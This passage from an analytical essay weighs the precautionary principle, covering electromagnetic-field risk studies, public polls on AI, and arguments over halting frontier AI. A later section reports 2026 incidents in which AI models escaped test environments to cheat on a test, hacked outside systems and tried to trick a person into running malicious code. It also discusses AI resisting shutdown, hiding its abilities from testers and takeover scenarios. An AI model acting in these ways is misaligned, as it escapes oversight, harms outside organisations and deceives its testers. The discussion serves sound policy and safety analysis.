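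Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, repeated the comparison with 2,169 people in the same two countries and again found that simple tips neither increased worry nor reduced trust. A third group read the tips and an explanation of the difference between precaution and prevention. The researchers hoped the explanation would calm people by showing that precaution doesn't imply a proven danger. Average worry was highest in this group, at 3.61 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for the tips alone and 3.31 for the basic text. Only the difference between 3.61 and 3.31 was statistically significant. The explanation also made the text longer, and people may take a long text as a sign that the subject is serious.

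The type of precaution may explain why the newer studies found less alarm. The early experiments were mostly about measures that authorities take, such as stricter limits, whereas the recent ones gave people tips they could follow themselves. In both studies, Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues found that the tips made people more confident that they could reduce their own exposure. News of a stricter limit suggests a danger but gives readers nothing to do about it. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has compared the two types directly.

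Official advice may also alarm people because it can seem to contradict itself. One member of a British focus group found it odd to be told there was no evidence of risk and then advised to be careful. Another said of the government, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on." In the Australian experiment, Boehmert and colleagues tried to remove the apparent contradiction by explaining that the advice was only for people who were already concerned, but this made no difference. When they instead explained why the precautions work, people rated phones as more dangerous for anyone who didn't take the precautions.

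### Can precautionary advice make people feel ill?

Sunstein and others have claimed that precautions spread fear. Böhmert tested this with 298 students and found that precautionary advice made some of them rate mobile phones as more threatening, but didn't make them feel more anxious at the time. A slightly higher score on a questionnaire might not matter much.

Advice could also do harm through a nocebo response, in which people feel ill because they expect to. Some people report symptoms such as headaches near phones and masts. In double-blind tests, they can't detect whether an electromagnetic field is present, and a fake field can be enough to give them symptoms. In 2013, Witthöft and Rubin gave volunteers a fake wifi exposure after showing some of them an alarming BBC documentary about wifi. Volunteers who were already anxious reported more symptoms if they had seen the documentary.

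Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, tested whether the German radiation agency's much milder advice would have the same effect. All 137 participants, recruited in Karlsruhe, read the agency's statement that nobody has established any harm below the limits. About half also read its advice to keep exposure low, for example by using cables and not putting a router where people spend a lot of time. Each participant then sat alone in a room lined with radio-absorbing foam, facing a router with a large antenna, and switched it on six times, for two minutes each time. The router flashed and beeped but emitted no field, yet 61% of participants believed they had felt a field at least once.

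Before and after the exposure, participants rated 20 symptoms on a four-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.12 among those who had read the advice and by 0.09 among the others, a difference well within the range of chance. Those who had read the advice also thought they had felt the field more often, in an average of 2.1 of the six trials, compared with 1.5 for the others. Chance could also explain this difference, though less easily. The best predictor of a nocebo response was how dangerous people had considered these fields before coming to the laboratory.

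Boehmert and colleagues regard this as robust evidence that precautionary advice doesn't cause symptoms by itself. It is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a small one. Worried people were probably underrepresented, since some declined to take part once they learned what the study was about, saying they were exposed enough already. People also tend to fear routers less than phones or masts. More seriously, the advice didn't measurably raise the perceived risk of routers in this sample, so the experiment can't show what happens to people whom a precaution does alarm.

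### Public concern as evidence

Some advocates of precaution argue that regulators should take public concern into account when deciding whether to act. Concern does show which risks people are willing to accept, which a regulator needs to know when choosing a level of protection. But if earlier precautions helped to create the concern, it isn't independent evidence that a technology is dangerous, and a regulator who treated the extra concern as a new reason for precaution would be counting her own previous decision as evidence.

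The experiments suggest that this feedback is weak. Suppose 40% of a town's residents are worried about masts, and the council moves one away from a school. If everyone heard about the decision, an effect of the average size would raise the figure to about 47%, assuming that worry follows a bell curve. If only a third heard, it would rise to about 42%. That may be more realistic, since fewer than a third of people in the British survey recognised the leaflet's recommendations. Most of the experiments measured the effect within minutes, so it might also fade. Still, if the council moved a second mast because concern had grown, it would be acting without any new evidence about radiation.

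The feedback is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Greece has stricter exposure limits than the international commission recommends, and Greeks in the 2026 study were more worried than Germans, averaging 4.30 out of 7 compared with 2.55. The limits may have alarmed people, or people may have demanded them because they were already worried. Greeks also trust the authorities less, which could contribute to both the worry and the strict limits. The gap between the countries is about six times the largest difference in worry that any text produced in that study. Reading about precautions therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, although years of living under strict limits might have more effect than one text.

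Even when a precaution causes concern, the concern may be justified. If a factory notice about asbestos dust had frightened British workers in 1898, they would have been right to be afraid. People often have good reason to treat a precaution as a sign of danger, because officials may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. This inference is wrong when officials act only to calm people, but the public usually can't tell when they are doing that.

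Wiedemann and Schütz count the added worry as a harm in itself because it reduces people's well-being. That is fair if phones are safe, but Boehmert and colleagues point out that raising concern is a reasonable goal for a proven danger such as smoking. The value of changing people's behaviour also depends on whether the danger is real. In Cousin and Siegrist's experiment, 54% of people whose brochure recommended precautions changed how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of the others. If phones cause cancer, the advice may have protected some of them. If not, it inconvenienced them for no benefit. Böhmert argues that every new study that finds no harm reduces the likely benefit of such advice, while the worry it causes remains. At some point, health authorities should therefore stop giving it.

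These studies all concern electromagnetic fields, and Böhmert leaves open whether the results apply to other risks. News that a company has delayed an AI model for safety reasons is more like news of the Swiss limits than like advice to use a headset, because ordinary users can't apply the precaution themselves. If the early texts were alarming for that reason, the delay might alarm people too. But people may depend less on official signals about AI, because they can try a chatbot and form their own opinion of it, whereas they can't see or feel a radio wave. They may also trust an AI company less than a radiation agency, and so doubt its reasons for the delay.

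## How precautionary are people about advanced AI?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The share who chose "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

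Other polls also show more negative than positive views of AI, but the share of positive answers varies widely. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited samples, all of which show this pattern. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

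Opinion also varies by region. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup found a similar pattern, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

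### Why "too fast" isn't enough

People can think AI is moving too fast without being troubled by uncertainty about its dangers. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagines driverless trucks running day and night and taking his job. He knows quite well what the technology would do, and he would probably want it slowed even if every expert agreed with him about its effects. In the poll they reported, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

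A Quinnipiac question from September 2026 comes closer to the conditions for applying the principle because it mentions a very severe harm. When asked how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of respondents said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right, but "could potentially" covers everything from a likely disaster to a remote one, and people could say they were concerned without giving anything up.

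In Pew surveys, Americans more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Pew changed its wording slightly over that period, but surely not enough to account for the whole shift. Fear of the unfamiliar doesn't explain the trend well. If people were wary of AI only because it was new, they should have relaxed as they got used to it. AI also changed a great deal in those five years, so people may have been responding to new evidence.

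### One question about precaution

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked about the precautionary principle directly. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,330 American adults from a commercial panel. The sample matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race but wasn't random. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that scientists should hold back further AI applications until they "understand all of the problems that might arise". Another item measured support for innovation with the statement that Silicon Valley's innovators should have "the freedom to innovate and progress" while planning intelligently for side effects.

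The researchers then estimated how each answer related to other attitudes, holding constant factors such as sex, education and trust in science.

| For each extra point of agreement | Precaution item | Innovation item |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about uses of AI | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.07 | +0.38 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | −0.16 | +0.36 |

Someone who strongly agreed with the precaution item would be about 1.3 points more concerned, on a seven-point scale, than an otherwise similar person who strongly disagreed, but only about 0.4 points less supportive of developing AI. The same comparison for the innovation item gives a difference of about 2.3 points in support.

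One interpretation is that people who favour precaution want AI developed carefully rather than stopped, as someone who chooses release with safeguards would. The study's results fit this interpretation but can't establish it, because the precaution item is so easy to agree with. Hardly anyone would say that scientists should release things they don't understand, and the item doesn't mention any drawback to waiting. Taken literally, it is also one of the strictest rules in this debate. Nobody can foresee every problem, so following it would mean never releasing anything. A person who wants a few more tests and a person who wants no more AI could both give it a 7. If many did, the item would predict their support for AI poorly.

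By contrast, a strong link between the innovation item and support for developing AI is unsurprising, because wanting AI companies to be free to innovate is nearly the same attitude as wanting AI developed. The item also names Silicon Valley, so it partly measures what people think of the companies there. In addition, some people who rate almost any statement highly would agree with both items and support development too, which would strengthen the innovation item's positive link and hide part of the precaution item's negative one. The gap between 0.07 and 0.38 therefore probably makes precaution look less important than it is.

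### Airline safety and a ten-year wait

A better question would make people pay for their caution. Psychologists at the University of Queensland put several such trades to 933 Australians in the 2025 edition of their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). They compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). One of the researchers set out the main results in an article arguing for regulation, Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*:

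- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The airline question resembles the precaution item in the American survey, because respondents can say they want AI to be very safe without giving anything up. Their answers could still reflect a precautionary view. Aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before an airliner carries passengers, and some respondents may have wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof. Others may have been thinking of how rarely planes crash.

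Noetel compares this expectation with forecasts of the danger and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too risky. For flying, he gives both a one in 30 million risk of death per flight and a total of about 150 deaths a year. The 4,000 must be a multiple of the yearly deaths, although a reader could easily take it as a multiple of the risk per flight. It implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, which matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day if each carries about 330 people. Spread over the world's population, 600,000 deaths a year would give each person about a one in 14,000 chance of dying from AI each year, roughly 2,000 times the risk of a single flight.

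The two death tolls also rest on very different evidence. The figure for flying is a count of deaths in plane crashes, whereas the figure for AI comes from forecasters' judgements about something that has never happened. In the terminology of precaution, flying is a risk and AI catastrophe is an uncertainty, and a precise-looking ratio between the two tolls hides that difference.

Noetel doesn't define "catastrophic" in the article, but his figures suggest a rough scale. His 600,000 deaths a year would add up to about 45 million by 2100. If that is based on his lowest forecast, a 2% chance of catastrophe by then, the average catastrophe would kill a little over two billion people, about a quarter of humanity. Presumably some of the disasters the forecasters had in mind would kill everyone and others far fewer. Respondents could have imagined something different, and how cautious their answers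 look depends on what they imagined.

### Would an expected-value calculation give the same answers?

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% would prevent about 370 million deaths in expectation (4.5% of 8.2 billion). In return, people would go without the benefits of advanced AI for ten years. Counting lives alone, the delay has the higher expected value unless AI would have saved more than 37 million people a year, well over half of the roughly 60 million who die annually from all causes. Someone might well accept the delay on these grounds without relying on the precautionary principle. If a catastrophe would kill only a quarter of humanity, the threshold falls to about nine million a year. The choice is then harder, but accepting the delay would still be far from excessively cautious.

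The answers about a 50-year delay suggest more caution. This delay would prevent the same number of deaths, but it is only worth it if AI would have saved fewer than about seven million people a year. Most of today's adults would also be old or dead before any benefit arrived. The support may reflect a real willingness to wait, but people are often insensitive to quantities in hypothetical questions, and some might have given the same answer about a delay of 20 or 100 years.

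Refusing the 1% risk is more revealing. Suppose again that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the average person has about 40 years left. Accepting the offer would then cause 82 million deaths in expectation, a loss of about 3 billion years of life. If all goes well, everyone gains 20 years, or about 160 billion years in total. The gain is about fifty times the loss, even without counting the benefits of solving climate change, and the ratio would be higher if some people survived the catastrophe.

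For one person, accepting means living another 60 years if things go well and none if they don't, while refusing means living another 40. The rules for choosing acts give very different limits on the chance of catastrophe she should accept:

| Rule | Accept the offer if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| Expected years of life | about 33% |
| Buchak's rule, with a power of 2.5 | about 15% |
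| Maximin | no chance is low enough |

Even a person close to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution would accept a risk fifteen times as large as the one half of Australians rejected. If those respondents were trying to maximize the years of life of people now alive, their reasoning was close to maximin.

They may have been considering future generations, whom human extinction would prevent from existing. A respondent who gives future people the same weight as present ones could refuse on expected value alone if she thinks humanity would otherwise last more than about 2,000 years at its present size. This assumes that later generations would get the longer lives some other way. If they never would, refusing would deprive future people of longer lives too, and the argument for refusing would be much weaker.

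Some people probably didn't believe the offer. Only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and a person who distrusts the companies has reason to doubt both that AI would solve climate change and that the risk would be as low as 1%. Others may not have wanted 20 more years, especially if they pictured being in poor health. Others may have objected to gambling with the lives of people who hadn't agreed to it, an objection that applies whatever the odds are and even if they are known exactly.

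Probability neglect could also explain many refusals, since few outcomes arouse stronger feelings than the end of humanity. A similar number of refusals at a risk of one in a million would be a sign of this.

Both trades also state the probability of catastrophe. Some respondents may have believed the 1% figure and refused in order to avoid a known risk, which doesn't show how they handle uncertainty. Others may have been reasoning in a precautionary way, refusing because they suspected that nobody could really know the figure. The survey records both as the same answer. It does show that many people will give up a very large benefit to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, which the Norwegian and Spanish questions about technology in general couldn't show because they named no benefit. At least some of the other half of the sample would presumably take the bargain.

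### How the question changes the answer

Polling organisations get different results partly because they offer different answers. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that on some questions about AI around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when it is offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". An AP-NORC poll seven months later, which had few undecided people, found 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The share saying "too fast" was practically the same, so most of the undecided seem to have moved to the other two answers. The polls used different panels at different times, but the comparison suggests that the share who think AI is moving too fast depends little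 on whether "not sure" is offered, while the small share who find it too slow depends on it much more.

Questions about halting AI are more sensitive to wording. In 2023, more than a thousand people, including technology leaders, signed an open letter calling for a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov asked Americans about such a pause in three ways and found between 58% and 61% in favour. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked a similar question in more neutral terms and found 51% support. Its question mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave the number, and it included the view of other leaders who disagreed. The opposing view may not explain the lower figure, since one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. About half the public backed a pause even with the more neutral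 wording, although a person could easily agree to one without having thought about how long it should last or who would enforce it.

Different groups can respond very differently to the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the next year. The students may have known more about AI, had more to gain from it or been less inclined to agree with survey statements in general.

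Many polls are commissioned by organisations with a position of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a survey about "superhuman" AI in October 2025. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Agreeing with this doesn't necessarily mean expecting harm, because a person can also expect the safeguards to be in place. The survey also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to see its risks as a good reason not to develop it. This doesn't clearly show that understanding AI leads to concern, because the quiz that measured knowledge included questions about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. High scores therefore partly reflected having heard alarming news about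 AI.

A sponsor's interests can also make a result more convincing. Gallup ran a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with keeping the United States ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The question at least presented slower development as a drawback of caution, and the sponsor had no obvious reason to understate that drawback. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about her bank details would choose the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

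Survey questions that force a choice tend to make the public look more decided than it is. In December 2025, Fox News reported that eight in ten American voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who wanted both had to pick one. In an Australian poll of 2,010 people in January 2026, people preferred balanced regulation when it was available, but 69% chose strict rules when it wasn't, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). SARA also forced a choice, and 72% of its respondents wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. On this evidence, most people lean towards caution when they have to choose, but many would prefer a middle option.

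### Wanting AI and wanting it controlled

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same of promoting technological innovation. At least about three in ten must therefore have thought both were highly important, and the true share is probably much larger.

Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog reports that 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country agreed. These optimists may want regulation to make a technology they value safer, since a general dislike of AI can't be their reason.

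We would expect that combination if people followed Steel's proportional version of the principle, which favors safeguards over a ban when safeguards are enough. But people also support regulation for other reasons, including jobs, privacy and the cost of electricity, and asking whether there is "too little" regulation doesn't show which reasons they have.

In SARA, nine in ten respondents also said that measures such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI. People with an absolute objection to AI, like the Americans who opposed modified food however small the risks, would have no reason to say that. People reasoning in a precautionary way would, because tests and audits produce evidence about safety. So would people who merely distrust the companies, and distrust is common. When asked what stops people from using AI, 32% of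 respondents chose a lack of trust in its makers, second only to privacy at 57%. An independent audit would reassure distrustful people because the company didn't conduct it, and precautionary people because of what the auditors found. To distinguish between these motives, a survey would have to ask people about a company they trust that has done very little testing, and about one they distrust that has passed every test.

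## Does the principle support slowing or halting frontier AI?

Public support for caution doesn't show that caution is justified. The precautionary argument for slowing AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. This possibility is scientifically plausible.
3. Nobody can reliably estimate its probability.
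4. People who wait for proof of the danger may be too late to prevent it.
5. Development should therefore slow or stop until the developers show that it is safe.

The first four claims don't establish the fifth. Under the Rio wording, they show only that governments can't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Justifying a halt also requires showing that milder safeguards wouldn't be enough and that people can accept losing the benefits AI would have brought. The argument's supporters disagree mostly about these two points.

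The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even less excuse than the driver, because they don't know the odds, are risking eight billion lives, and have asked almost nobody's permission. He concludes that they should stop, and that governments should make them if they won't. He places the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a model's risk is small before releasing it.

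The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from a similar idea but doesn't call for a halt. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. He mainly criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Since wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, he thinks those who dismiss it need a much stronger case. Someone could accept this rule about evidence and still favour nothing more drastic than research and regulation.

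Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes a position between the two in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would enforce the ban by limiting computing power. Companies could keep building what he calls "Tool AI", which lacks that combination.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

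Häggström argues that AI is dangerous because machines could become far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, this may happen soon, and such machines may have goals their makers didn't intend. The argument relies partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that some steps are useful for almost any goal. A machine built to win chess tournaments can't win them if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody had told it to value survival. Acquiring money and computers would also be useful for almost any goal. To the objection that a chatbot can only produce text, Häggström replies that AI agents already use the internet, and that an AI could persuade or pay people to act for it.

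It is unclear how far this reasoning goes. Replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI might want some power but not enough to destroy humanity, much as most states don't try to wipe out every rival. But states hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and people might be unable to hurt a much more powerful AI. These doubts make a catastrophe seem less likely but don't rule it out, so they bear more on whether the possibility is plausible enough to act on than on whether AI could cause one.

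### What the experts think

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at practically zero. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since a risk can deserve researchers' concern even if it is generally overstated.

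The answers fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can switch off and others as an agent that might resist. The least worried tended to know least about research on AI safety, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but it could equally be that people who find the danger far-fetched don't read about it. The response rate was 10%, so the percentages are a rough guide at best, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

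The precautionary principle doesn't require a majority of experts to share a concern. Scientists worried about AI easily meet the standard in the World Trade Organization's asbestos ruling, that minority opinion be qualified and respected. But the opinion of someone who hasn't studied the arguments is poor evidence on either side. Under David Resnik's test, support for a claimed risk can include a close precedent or a fit with accepted theory. There is no accepted theory of what a very capable AI would do, so the behaviour of existing systems is important evidence.

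### The escapes of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers, and they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it learned who was responsible. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. She wrote that people in the industry had long expected such an incident but still didn't know how to prevent one.

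Other developers then reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which its Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left them connected. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reports that British government testers caught the two companies' agents taking unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person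 into running malicious code.

Sceptics accept these facts but deny that they point towards catastrophe. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks that OpenAI used its own carelessness to advertise how powerful its models are. The company had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and failed to contain the models properly. In her view, legislators who imagine a rogue machine will favour a kill switch, but the incident calls for independent audits, mandatory reporting and liability for harm to outsiders. Anthropic likewise found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it was also discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

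Another sceptical argument is that AI's dangers would develop slowly enough for people to notice problems and correct them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They distinguish between inventing a model, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, they expect a great deal of slow product-building and adoption before AI could cause a catastrophe. But the Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view, because the models did their damage from inside a laboratory, before any customer had adopted the unreleased one.

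Klonick's diagnosis is compatible with the precautionary argument, because if careless companies build dangerous systems, their carelessness is part of the danger. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, makes the related point that a company can be to blame for its models' behaviour even if it doesn't fully control them.

The incidents therefore give direct evidence for part of the feared sequence. Agents took forbidden routes to the goals people had given them, one group broke out of its confinement, and in Anthropic's case about three months passed between the earliest incident and its discovery. Nobody has seen an AI survive outside a laboratory against determined opposition, or come close to overpowering a government. In the classification that Beyleveld and Brownsword cite for modified crops, the catastrophe remains a hypothetical risk,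 but it is much harder to call it speculative than it was before the incidents. That is enough to support the second premise, though it isn't evidence that catastrophe is likely.

### Unknown odds and late warnings

Cappelen and colleagues try to make the probability of catastrophe easier to estimate by listing four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, people might ban it, its goals might be compatible with ours, or we might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. Suppose each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance of failing, the result is 41%. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach widely different totals. The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that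 the list may be incomplete because well-behaved AIs might restrain the others, in which case the method overestimates the risk.

So the third premise is sound, though not everyone who worries about AI needs it. Häggström calculates that if a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even a one in a million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths from a single product. He doesn't rest his case on this figure, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses runs into the same problem as Pascal's wager. He thinks the actual risk is above 10%, and at that level expected value alone would be a strong argument for caution. Uncertainty matters most to someone whose honest estimate of the risk ranges from almost zero to an alarming level.

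Proof came late for asbestos because the diseases took decades to appear. With AI, the worry is that the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Häggström compares this with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely. They recommended more work on the question in their report, but the test went ahead without it. The fear turned out to be groundless, but if it had been justified, no smaller accident could have warned them. Häggström also argues that a clever enough model could hide its abilities from its testers, and that testing is dangerous. The escapes of 2026 all happened during tests, which supports that last claim.

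The opposite view is that people learn to manage technologies by surviving their failures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. The essay warns that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without making anyone safer. Small accidents probably will teach developers a good deal. Anthropic, for example, began its review only because of OpenAI's disclosure. But according to the essay, a working network of response teams took until about 2005 to build, and this way of learning works only if people can recover from every failure along the way.

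### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Of the rules for choosing acts, Stephen Gardiner's restricted maximin is the easiest to defend, so it is a good test of whether precaution supports a halt. AI clearly meets his condition that decision-makers lack reliable probabilities. It also meets his condition that the feared outcomes be realistic, if "realistic" means scientifically plausible rather than likely.

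Gardiner's condition that the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes is harder to assess. Extinction is unacceptable, but maximin favours a halt only if development *with safeguards* could also cause it. If Klonick's audits and containment rules limited the damage as effectively as the safeguards in the three-option case, Gardiner's rule wouldn't require a halt. Häggström argues that nobody can currently show that they would. Whether safeguards would work that well is the main factual disagreement between people who want AI regulated and people who want it stopped.

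The remaining condition is that people care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The taxi example easily meets this condition because the passengers would gain only five minutes, and Gardiner thinks climate policy plausibly meets it too. Frontier AI may not meet it, because forgoing the technology could mean forgoing cures for major diseases, which would matter a great deal to people who have them.

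Aguirre's proposal is the best attempt to meet the condition. If specialised or closely supervised tools could provide most of the medical and scientific benefits, a halt would give up only what autonomous, general, superhuman systems could have added. He may be right that they could, but this is a prediction, and the companies are spending their money on the opposite one. A temporary stop also sacrifices less than a permanent one, because many of the benefits would arrive late instead of never, although the delay would still harm people who needed them sooner.

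The "guaranteed" minimum is doubtful as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. If he is right about those threats, people who halt AI could still face extinction, so the worst outcome is the same whether they halt or continue, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the danger while the United States and China carried on. Europe would lose the benefits and remain exposed to the catastrophe.

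The Australians who refused the 1% risk in the SARA survey may well value safety in the way Gardiner's condition requires, but many others probably don't. His rule therefore only weakly supports a permanent halt on all frontier AI. It supports an internationally agreed stop on the most autonomous and capable systems much more strongly, if the stop is temporary and leaves useful tools available.

### The scope problem

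Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard of safety. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to human survival from AI, but he doesn't say whether it applies to each model, each year or the whole development of AI. Risk per flight is a sensible measure for aviation because airlines keep flying after a crash, but nobody could carry on after human extinction, so the relevant measure for AI is the total chance that it ever causes extinction.

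Anyone who applies the precautionary principle has to decide which choices to assess together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses this difficulty, drawing on Johanna Thoma's article "Time for Caution". In what Thoma calls cumulative risk cases, each act adds too little danger to trigger the principle, but the whole series adds more than enough. Knowing that the total is close to the limit may not help, because the limit is usually vague and no single further act seems to cross it.

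Suppose companies release 100 models in succession. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster if the earlier ones haven't, and the principle applies to any risk above 1%. The chance of a release causing no disaster is 0.999, so the chance of a disaster within the first *n* releases is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Models released | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.996% |
| 11 | 1.09% |
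| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

A regulator who examines each model separately will never apply the principle, and if each model is also very useful, she may approve all 100 after an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. A regulator who applies the same rule to the same facts but examines the whole series faces a 9.5% chance of disaster, which calls for caution under the principle. Häggström gives a similar warning about Aaronson's 2%. If every release were allowed to carry that much risk, a disaster would become more likely than not after 35 releases.

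The calculation assumes that each model brings a separate risk. If the danger depended instead on a single unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces treacherous machines, each harmless release would be some evidence that the next was safe, and the total risk would be lower. But developers make each model more capable than the last, so good behaviour by a weak model may be only weak evidence that a stronger one is safe.

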